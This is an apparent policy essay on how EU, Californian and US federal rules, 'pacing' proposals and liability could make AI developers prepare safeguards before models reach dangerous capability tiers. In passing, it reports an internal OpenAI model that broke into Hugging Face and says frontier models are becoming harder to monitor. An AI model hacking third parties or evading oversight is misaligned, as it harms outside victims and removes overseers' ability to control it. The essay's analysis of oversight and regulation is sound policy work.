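Measure 1.1 of the code requires a company to describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, including tiers its models have not reached. The description only has to be "high-level", so a company could probably comply and still choose specific measures later, as Google DeepMind prefers to do. The company must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its reasons, assumptions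 and uncertainties. The estimate applies whether or not the company releases the model, so it should cover internal models like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

Measure 1.3 requires a company to review its framework at least every 12 months once it has a model on the market. The review must consider how the company expects to develop, release and use its models over the following 12 months. If the company might fall short of its framework without more safeguards, it must write a plan to fix the problem. It must review the framework sooner if it has good reason to think the framework will become inadequate, for example because a model is likely to gain materially different capabilities.

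The code also requires a company to give the AI Office a report before releasing a model. The report includes how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ, and which new safeguards it plans for them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that a company must give the people responsible for systemic risk adequate staff, money, information and computing power. This would let the AI Office ask whether a safety team has the means to carry out its plans.

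The AI Office can learn from these documents when a company expects to need a safeguard and roughly what the safeguard is, but the company doesn't have to estimate how long it will take to build. Without that estimate, nobody can work out when the company needs to start building it.

### An adequate estimate and an evasive one

METR (2025) wrote an example framework that companies can adapt. Its template for a tier estimate has blanks for the probability of exceeding the current highest tier within a given number of months, and for the dates by which the company thinks there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of exceeding it. It also has blanks for the justification, the assumptions and the main uncertainties. The following two examples, one filled in well and one badly, are invented.

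**Adequate estimate**

> Our best model succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 20 hours. Our next tier starts at 80 hours. We see a 10% chance of having a model that reaches it, released or not, within 4 months, a 50% chance within 7 and a 90% chance within 14. The 7-month estimate assumes that task length keeps doubling every three and a half months, as it has for the past year. Our next large training run could bring the date forward, and a shortage of chips could delay it. The safeguards for this tier will take six months to install.

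**Evasive estimate**

> AI progress is rapid and hard to predict. Based on internal expertise and external research, we consider it reasonably foreseeable that we will exceed our current highest tier within one to five years, depending on technical and commercial developments. We will keep reviewing this estimate and adopt appropriate safeguards.

The evasive estimate contains a range, a justification of sorts and an admission of uncertainty, so it might pass a check that looked only for those elements. But it doesn't help anyone decide when to begin six months of work, and for the first year only the tier's arrival could show it to be wrong.

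A regulator can act on the adequate estimate. Moving from 20 to 80 hours takes two doublings, or seven months, so the company needs to start within a month to be ready by the middle date. If it wants no more than a 10% chance of being unprepared, it should have started two months ago. That calculation depends on the last sentence of the estimate, which the code doesn't require.

Even a careful estimate depends on where the company draws its tiers. If this company started the tier at 160 hours instead of 80, the middle date would be three and a half months later, even though its models were the same. Martino Lena argues more generally that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms companies partly define for themselves, and that companies don't have to disclose that decisions such as when to stop testing are choices. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them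 visible without dictating them. For forecasts, this would require a company to explain why it started a tier at one level of ability and not another.

### What companies have disclosed

Signatories must give the AI Office their full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, but the public gets much less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the framework it uses for the EU, and also serves as the company's framework under Californian law. It defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but contains no estimate of when OpenAI will reach the next tier in any of them. OpenAI may have given estimates to the AI Office privately, but if so, outsiders can't check how good they were.

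OpenAI's third and highest cyber tier has almost the same definition as Critical in its *Preparedness Framework*, and the company concluded in September that Astra was Critical. Unless it has since added a fourth tier, its best model has already reached the top of its cyber scale, and it has no next tier to forecast. The summary also sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the code requires them for this risk. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

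Anthropic's date of early 2027 for automated research comes closer to a public tier forecast, but it is the earliest date Anthropic considers plausible, with no probability attached. Anthropic also gave it in its own policy documents, not as an estimate under the code.

Companies might be franker if they could forecast anonymously. The code allows them to use forecasts they produce together, and in March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed pooling anonymous forecasts. The pooled forecasts would give the AI Office a view of the whole industry without revealing any one company's plans. A company whose forecast was far from the others would also have a reason to reconsider it.

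The drawback of pooling forecasts is that companies differ. Suppose five developers expect to reach a tier in 5, 8, 12, 15 and 24 months. The median forecast is 12 months, but the leading developer has only 5 months to prepare, and it might prefer to cite the pooled figure. The AI Office also couldn't hold a company to an anonymous forecast. Pooling could therefore be a useful supplement to each company's own estimate but a poor replacement for it.

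The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision on the idea. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, which covers a meeting on 17 July 2026, mentions no decision on forecasts. The participants discussed clauses that let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor is deploying potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office emphasised that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A company that expects to rely on such a clause has less reason to finish its safeguards on time.

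### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office asked companies with systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler found the office very cooperative before August. The office now expects companies to have used that time to prepare their documents and either sign the code or comply in another way.

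By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That last question is about readiness, since a company that relies on monitoring needs to know whether it will still work on its next model. But the Commission asked it after incidents had occurred, and no public enforcement step appears to have dealt with a company's tier estimates.

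The AI Office would also need to verify what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and the AI Office to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The European Commission's *Call for participants* already invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. An evaluator inside a company could find out whether it was actually building the safeguards for the next tier, which a document alone can't establish.

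### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk that a model contributes to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

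These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. It must explain how the company:

- uses recognised standards and best practices;
- defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and tests for them;
- applies safeguards, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased model weights;
- responds to serious incidents;
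- governs its own compliance and updates the framework;
- manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, along with the reasons for it, within 30 days. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries give the state information about models the public has not seen. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a later version of its template, marks which parts come from the EU code and which from SB 53. It also includes a section for the internal-use reports.

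SB 53 doesn't require any developer to forecast when it will cross a threshold or to plan for a model it has not started building, so a company could comply fully without knowing what it will need next year. Some provisions do cover future models indirectly. A company may define a threshold that none of its models has crossed, and a summary of internal use may describe a model months before its release.

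California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. That is small compared with the maximum EU fine, which would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. The California rule turns a company's voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to leave ambitious promises out of its framework. A developer with dated goals like those in Anthropic's Roadmap would be legally safer if it published them in a separate document.

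*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes a different purpose for the law, which is to produce evidence for later policy. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers can easily act too early and entrench bad rules, or wait too long and leave people exposed. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

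On that view, California can reasonably leave out a forecasting duty while it finds out what is happening and decides what to require. But some safeguards take a long time to build, so if California learns about a danger only when a company reports it from internal use, it may be too late to prepare. Ziosi and colleagues, who see part of this problem, think California will need stronger evaluation capacity, better information about serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

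One of the early choices the report examines is how much detail California expects in a framework. The state could interpret SB 53 as requiring companies to explain their next threshold and the safeguards that go with it, or as requiring only a general description of their process. Under either interpretation, lawmakers would probably have to amend the law to require dated forecasts.

### The White House Accord

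The US government has so far preferred voluntary agreements to regulation, although Congress is considering stronger bills. On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

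Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, signed the accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan for self-regulation, centred on independent audits and internal controls. The phrase "morally binding" also appears in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). A company that breaks its word therefore risks its reputation and its relationship with the administration, but faces no legal penalty.

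The accord originally had no dates. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, began work in October by telling developers to report incidents. In early December the task force agreed on deadlines with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has promised.

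| Deadline | Promise |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated roadmap of technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum company standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent board members to check compliance |

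The roadmap is the promise most relevant to readiness. If all six companies keep it, Anthropic will no longer be the only developer with a public list of dated safety goals, and outsiders will be able to compare the companies' plans. The accord also covers Meta, which has not signed the EU code.

However, the published promises don't tie the roadmap to any future capability. A company could list controls for the models it already has, choose easy dates and meet them all. The auditors might expose a weak plan, but Stan notes that they have no deadline to finish. Companies would also have less than a month to produce the roadmap, unless they had already started planning. That is enough time to write down existing plans but probably not to work out what a much more capable model would require.

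### Whether a forecast leads to preparation

The main weakness of a forecasting duty is that a company can file a careful forecast and then do nothing about it. Writing "50% within seven months" takes almost no effort, while the safeguards may require expensive engineering and delay a release. A company already inclined to neglect that work may well do so even after filing a forecast.

The EU code partly addresses this in Measure 4.2. If a company can reasonably foresee that the risk from a model will soon be unacceptable, it must, before proceeding, take measures to keep the risk acceptable. But this duty applies to a particular model, and METR quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's life begins at the start of its large pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training. If a model will cross a tier four months into its training and the safeguard takes a year to build,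 a duty that starts with the training begins eight months too late. Before training starts, the AI Office would have to rely on the annual review and its requirement for a plan.

The best reply to the objection is that a forecast creates a dated record, which the AI Office can compare with what happened instead of relying on what the company's staff remember or choose to emphasise after an incident. A company that expected a capability within seven months can't later claim that nobody could have seen it coming, and one that expected it in three years must explain why it was so wrong.

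Astra is a good opportunity to do this. OpenAI had signed the code, so its framework should have contained an estimate of when its models would reach the top cyber tier. If OpenAI predicted the date fairly accurately, the AI Office could ask why OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still lacked safeguards for that level when Astra arrived. If OpenAI predicted a much later date, the AI Office could be more suspicious of its other forecasts. As far as the public record shows, nobody has made this comparison.

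The code could also penalize poor foresight. When a company judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties, and Samwald and colleagues give the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. The AI Office could argue that a company whose models keep reaching tiers earlier than forecast needs a wider margin, and therefore earlier safeguards. It is unclear whether a timeline forecast counts as a similar assessment, but the argument seems reasonable.

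A record of forecasts can also make companies less candid. Under Measure 4.2, an early forecast is evidence that a danger was foreseeable, so a company's lawyers may prefer a forecast range wide enough to fit almost any outcome. The code treats what companies submit about future developments as subject to change, which should protect a company that made an honest mistake, but companies still have a reason to be vague. The record also has less effect when only the AI Office can see the forecasts, because customers, investors and insurers can't reward the companies that prepared.

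The AI Office could make the forecasts much more useful even if they became no more accurate. Under its power to request information, it could ask a company how long each safeguard for the next tier will take to build and when work on it will start, then check a few months later whether the work has begun.

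## Proposals to tie the pace of AI development to safety progress

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would go further than the EU's forecasting duty by letting a developer advance only as fast as its safeguards allow. Supporters call this "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level, in one country or worldwide.

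*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

### How a limit could reward preparation

Suppose two developers reach the same capability threshold at the same time, but one has finished its safeguards and the other needs eight more months. If the rule blocks only release, the slower company loses eight months of sales but can still use its new model to help build the next one. If the rule also blocks internal use and further training, the company loses eight months of research as well, while its rival continues. Companies care a lot about being first, so the broader rule probably gives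 them a much stronger reason to start work on safeguards early.

A legal limit would also ease the problem that led Anthropic to drop its implied promise to pause, because it would bind the company's rivals too, at least within one country.

However, a limit on the pace of development rewards preparation only if it lets better-prepared companies move faster, and several current proposals would slow every company equally.

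### Approval, caps and waiting periods

Requiring approval rewards preparation most directly. Before a developer starts a large training run or uses a new model internally, it has to persuade an authority that it can keep the risk acceptable. It can start immediately if its safeguards are finished, and otherwise has to wait.

A cap limits how fast models may improve. For example, a regulator could let a model's time horizon double no more than once every six months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The hypothetical developer in the EU example was two doublings from its next tier and expected to get there in seven months. Under this cap it would have at least twelve months, twice as long as it needs to install its safeguards. The cap would also make early-warning tests easier to design, because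 companies would know the maximum pace in advance.

Regulators could instead cap the computing power used for research. A California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). The bill would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A share is fairly easy to check, but a company can get around the cap by buying more chips. For example, under a 40% cap, a company that uses 600,000 of its 1 million chips for research could keep using all 600,000 once it owned 1.5 million.

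SB 27 also includes a waiting period. For a set time after a model's weights last change, the developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, but could still test it, train it further, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security.

Under a simple cap or waiting period, a company with excellent safeguards advances no faster than one with poor ones. Both get more time, and either could spend it on something other than safety. A regulator could reward preparation by giving well-prepared companies a higher cap or a shorter wait. But it would then have to judge their safeguards, and much of the appeal of a simple cap or waiting period is that it doesn't require this.

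### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in September. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed this with five principles for federal legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, set out in order:

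1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
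3. Embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee, would examine each company's safety practices.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei suggests that a significantly more capable model should wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop later ones, and that an agency should be able to lengthen the wait substantially.
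5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the fifth principle, Amodei appears to favor blocking models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than capping research compute. His package therefore combines approval with a waiting period. It would also have covered the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, although OpenAI was using that model only internally. But as under the EU code, the risk assessment comes when training begins, which may be too late for safeguards that take a long time to put in place.

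It is unclear how hard Anthropic will push for these proposals. Six weeks before the essay, Politico published a draft bill that the company was circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Amodei may have changed his mind or overruled his lobbyists. The next bill text that Anthropic supports will be better evidence of what it will push for than the essay.

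### What Anthropic's own steps achieve

Anthropic announced two voluntary steps with the principles. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

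The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated how long these steps would postpone dangerous capabilities, using a computer model in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the six-week training delay would postpone them by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of the delay, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods.

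The waiting period has a larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table combines its results with Lifland's median estimates.

| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
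| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

These delays are fairly short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose that each new model doubles the speed of research, and that the next one would take three months to develop with the newest model. During a two-month wait, the company uses the older model to do work that would take one month with the newest. It then needs two more months with the newest model, so the next one arrives after four months instead of three. But the company loses time with every generation, so the total delay can exceed the length of a single wait.

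The two sets of estimates agree reasonably well, but they are not independent because they come from the same model. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. He also assumed, generously, that a 60- to 90-day rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. Anthropic's experiment covers only those of its own models that advance the frontier. If its rivals don't wait, the effect on the industry will be smaller.

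Anthropic says the training delay is for concentrated work on security and alignment. Six weeks of that work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later than they otherwise would. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the work was valuable, because Anthropic's Roadmap has no dated alignment goal and its main security goal isn't due until July 2027.

Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This suggests that a developer can slow down slightly without alarming its shareholders, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

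### OpenAI's position

OpenAI accepts that the world may have to slow AI down but thinks governments should make that decision. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, held that no single lab, company or special interest group should set the pace. After the employees' statement in July, the company said that acceleration might at some point become so great that the world would need to pace it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call within a day (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI*, 2026).

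The June blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, before public release. It would not itself give anyone the power to set the pace of development. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so a company might benefit if CAISI were understaffed. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, similarly argues that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release.

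The blueprint is more useful on measurement. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop ways to measure recursive self-improvement. It also wants independent assessors to periodically check companies' figures and their internal use of highly capable models. A government would need measurements and checks like these before it could enforce any limit on capability growth. But OpenAI's plan only goes as far as informing policymakers, and it is unclear whether the company would now support a binding limit.

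### What three bills would ask about future models

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in what a developer would have to show about models it hasn't built yet.

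The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, is the only one of the three that directly addresses pace. CAISI could require a company to specify, and keep to, "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources it puts into development. A developer might have to state in advance how quickly its models would improve, and would break the law if they improved faster. The EU's forecasts carry no such consequence. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But the draft would not require CAISI to use these powers, and a company could keep within its bounds without having prepared any safeguards.

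Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. The developer would have to show that the finished model was acceptable, and independent organisations would do the testing. This is the familiar block on release, except that the company would no longer decide for itself whether its model had passed. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not suggest that a developer would have to plan for its next model.

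Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would probably learn the least from it about what they need to have ready next year.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also focus largely on finished systems. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said companies should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

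Timing is a more serious problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the rules on pace would probably not apply until mid-2028, more than a year after the earliest date Anthropic considers plausible for automated research. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but one academic told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto anything they passed.

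### Who decides, and what they measure

Under an approval system, someone has to judge whether safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks contested decisions are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but he would rather have the government make them than the companies. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process would make decisions fairer but not necessarily more accurate.

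A cap on capability growth needs a reliable measure of capability. METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic at 1.97, against a threshold of 2. If a cap had been set at that threshold, the estimate would have been under it by much less than the likely error, so a small error could have changed the result. Computing power is easier to count, but it is a worse guide to danger because better methods let a company do more with the same chips.

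A waiting period uses the simplest unit, calendar days. It doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is safe, only which models have to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes covering any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. If the rule instead compared each model with its immediate predecessor, a company could avoid waiting by improving in many small steps. Under annawang's version, the small steps add up until one of them triggers the wait.

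annawang suggests that the number of days could also increase, from about 10 at first to perhaps 90, because a short test is more likely to miss some problems in more capable models, such as those that appear only over long tasks or when many agents work together.

### Internal models and embedded evaluators

annawang's proposal also sets out how a limit could cover models that a company uses only internally. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and the waiting period would start then. Until it ended, the company could use that version only for safety testing, though it could continue training it. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early to respond to a specific incident.

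The hash proves which version a company registered and when, but not that the company is leaving that version alone or has registered every version it uses. Embedded evaluators could check this by looking at which models researchers use and how much computing power goes to research. They might also see whether a company was using the extra time to build safeguards, which matters particularly under a cap or waiting period because neither requires companies to do so. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators in companies to test models before internal use. Amodei's version would also allow independent evaluators, and Anthropic has already begun working with some.

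Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between such evaluators and bank regulators. Banks listen to regulators because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas the evaluators at Anthropic have no such power behind them. This difference is real, and access can also benefit the public less than it sounds, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. Evaluators could help enforce a pacing rule much more effectively if they reported directly to an agency that could stop a training run.

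### Whether rivals abroad would gain

A slowdown in the United States could help China catch up. To address this, Amodei proposes combining domestic limits with controls on chip exports, a ban on Chinese access to foreign data centres, better security for model weights, and action against distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones to some extent, because Chinese developers would have less capable models to distill and less advanced methods to steal.

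That argument is plausible but applies only to the part of Chinese progress that depends on American work. The risk also varies with the design. On Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait would use up about four months of any American lead to superintelligence. An approval system sets no limit on the delay, so a developer that can't make its safety case might wait for years. The delay from a cap could be anywhere between the two, depending on where the government sets it. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* thought that pacing "works only if it is done internationally".

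### A halt, a slower pace or no limit

The AI Futures Project wants to go much further than Amodei. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. Development of the most dangerous systems would wait until people knew with high confidence how to build them safely. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that an earlier version of the group's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040.

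The case for a halt depends on how long safety work will take. Lifland doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. If they need many years, the American lead is far too short, and only an international agreement can give them enough time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's position to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing down when you need to stop. He suggests that there might be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

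A halt might do little to reward an individual company for preparing. If it ended for everyone once researchers had solved the safety problem, each company would benefit from the others' work and have less reason to fund its own. Ending it separately for each company that could demonstrate safety would strongly reward preparation, but the halt would then amount to a strict approval system. In either case, someone would have to decide what counted as high confidence.

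Those who favour a managed pace think safety can catch up without halting AI development. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. He believes even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Governments could also start with a modest limit, learn whether it works and tighten it, which is easier than negotiating a worldwide halt. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes several of Amodei's principles but doubts his assumption that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

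Gould and Bostock also find that Amodei's proposals would not provide the year or two he wants. A 60-day wait would add only about a third of a year. His other principles might add more time, especially if the government blocked unsafe training runs, but nobody can estimate how much without knowing how strict the government would be.

Some people oppose any limit. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented from the call for pacing in September. A good argument for his side is that if AI will cure many diseases, every year of delay means more deaths like that of Amodei's father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay could also make AI harder to prepare for. annawang points out that if a rule holds back training while methods keep improving, the next model could be a much bigger jump than usual, and safeguards designed for gradual progress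 might then fail.

These are good reasons to be careful with long halts and rules that stop training, but they are much weaker objections to a short waiting period. annawang's version lets training continue for this reason, and customers could use a new model while its developer waited to use it for research.

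## Liability, insurance and money set aside in advance

Unlike an approval system or a cap, financial incentives don't need an official to decide how fast a company may go. If a developer expects to pay for the harm its models cause, it has a reason to finish its safeguards before that harm becomes possible, and it can choose the safeguards itself.

### How liability rewards preparation

Companies prepare too little partly because they would bear only a small share of the damage from a disaster. Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, could raise that share to 100%. It can also apply to unreleased models, like the one that broke into Hugging Face, and to dangers that no published threshold covers.

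What victims have to prove determines how much liability rewards preparation. Under a negligence rule, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was. American law already applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, and Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

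Strict liability gives a company more reason to invent new safeguards than negligence does. Suppose the usual precautions leave an expected $200 million of damage a year, and a new safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve it. Under strict liability, the company saves $100 million by spending $50 million. It would save nothing under a negligence rule, because the usual precautions already count as reasonable care and it owes no damages. Like the EU code, a negligence rule can discourage candid forecasts.

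Strict liability could discourage some useful AI products, because developers would pay for the harm without capturing all of the value. If a free medical chatbot saves lives, for example, the patients keep most of the benefit while the developer pays for the errors. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, overlooks this when it argues that if frontier AI creates more value than harm, building it should be profitable even for a company that pays for the harm.

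### Current law and proposed bills

The Trump administration wants to rely largely on existing liability law. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think it would work better than new rules. But courts have few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or on how careful its developer must be. The user's instructions also shape what an agent does, so the developer and the user can blame each other.

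The EU planned a directive on AI liability but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents involving AI agents.

Several American proposals would make developers' duties clearer:

- **SAFE AI Act.** Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues.
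- **CLAIM Act.** This draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- **Hawley–Murphy bill.** Developers and operators of AI agents would face civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
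- **AI LEAD Act.** The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary lists liability for defective design and for failure to warn.
- **Blackburn draft.** Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers. Courts would not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

Protecting third parties is important because a stranger whose computers an AI agent attacks, unlike a customer, cannot bargain with the developer over risk. Criminal liability could also deter executives whose company would be unable to pay damages.

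The RISE Act of 2025 takes the opposite approach. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as shielding developers from liability if they are transparent about training and specifications, which would reward disclosure. A similar shield could reward readiness if developers had to finish safeguards for their next capability threshold to qualify. However, such a shield would also leave some victims without compensation.

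The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, has drafted a model state bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few developers have access to the evidence. This is a fair point, but a company is least likely to be able to pay when the harm is catastrophic.

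### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected cost is $1 billion. A company with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than $100 billion, so it faces an expected cost of only $100 million. If a safeguard that removed the risk cost $300 million, society would gain $700 million from it, but the company would lose $200 million by building it.

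Even $100 billion is probably too high, because much of an AI developer's value comes from expected future profits, which investors would no longer count on after a disaster.

The limit also affects which dangers a company works on. A 1% chance of $100 billion in harm has the same expected cost of $1 billion, but the company would bear all of that cost. Liability would therefore give the company ten times as much reason to prevent the smaller disaster as the larger one.

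### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

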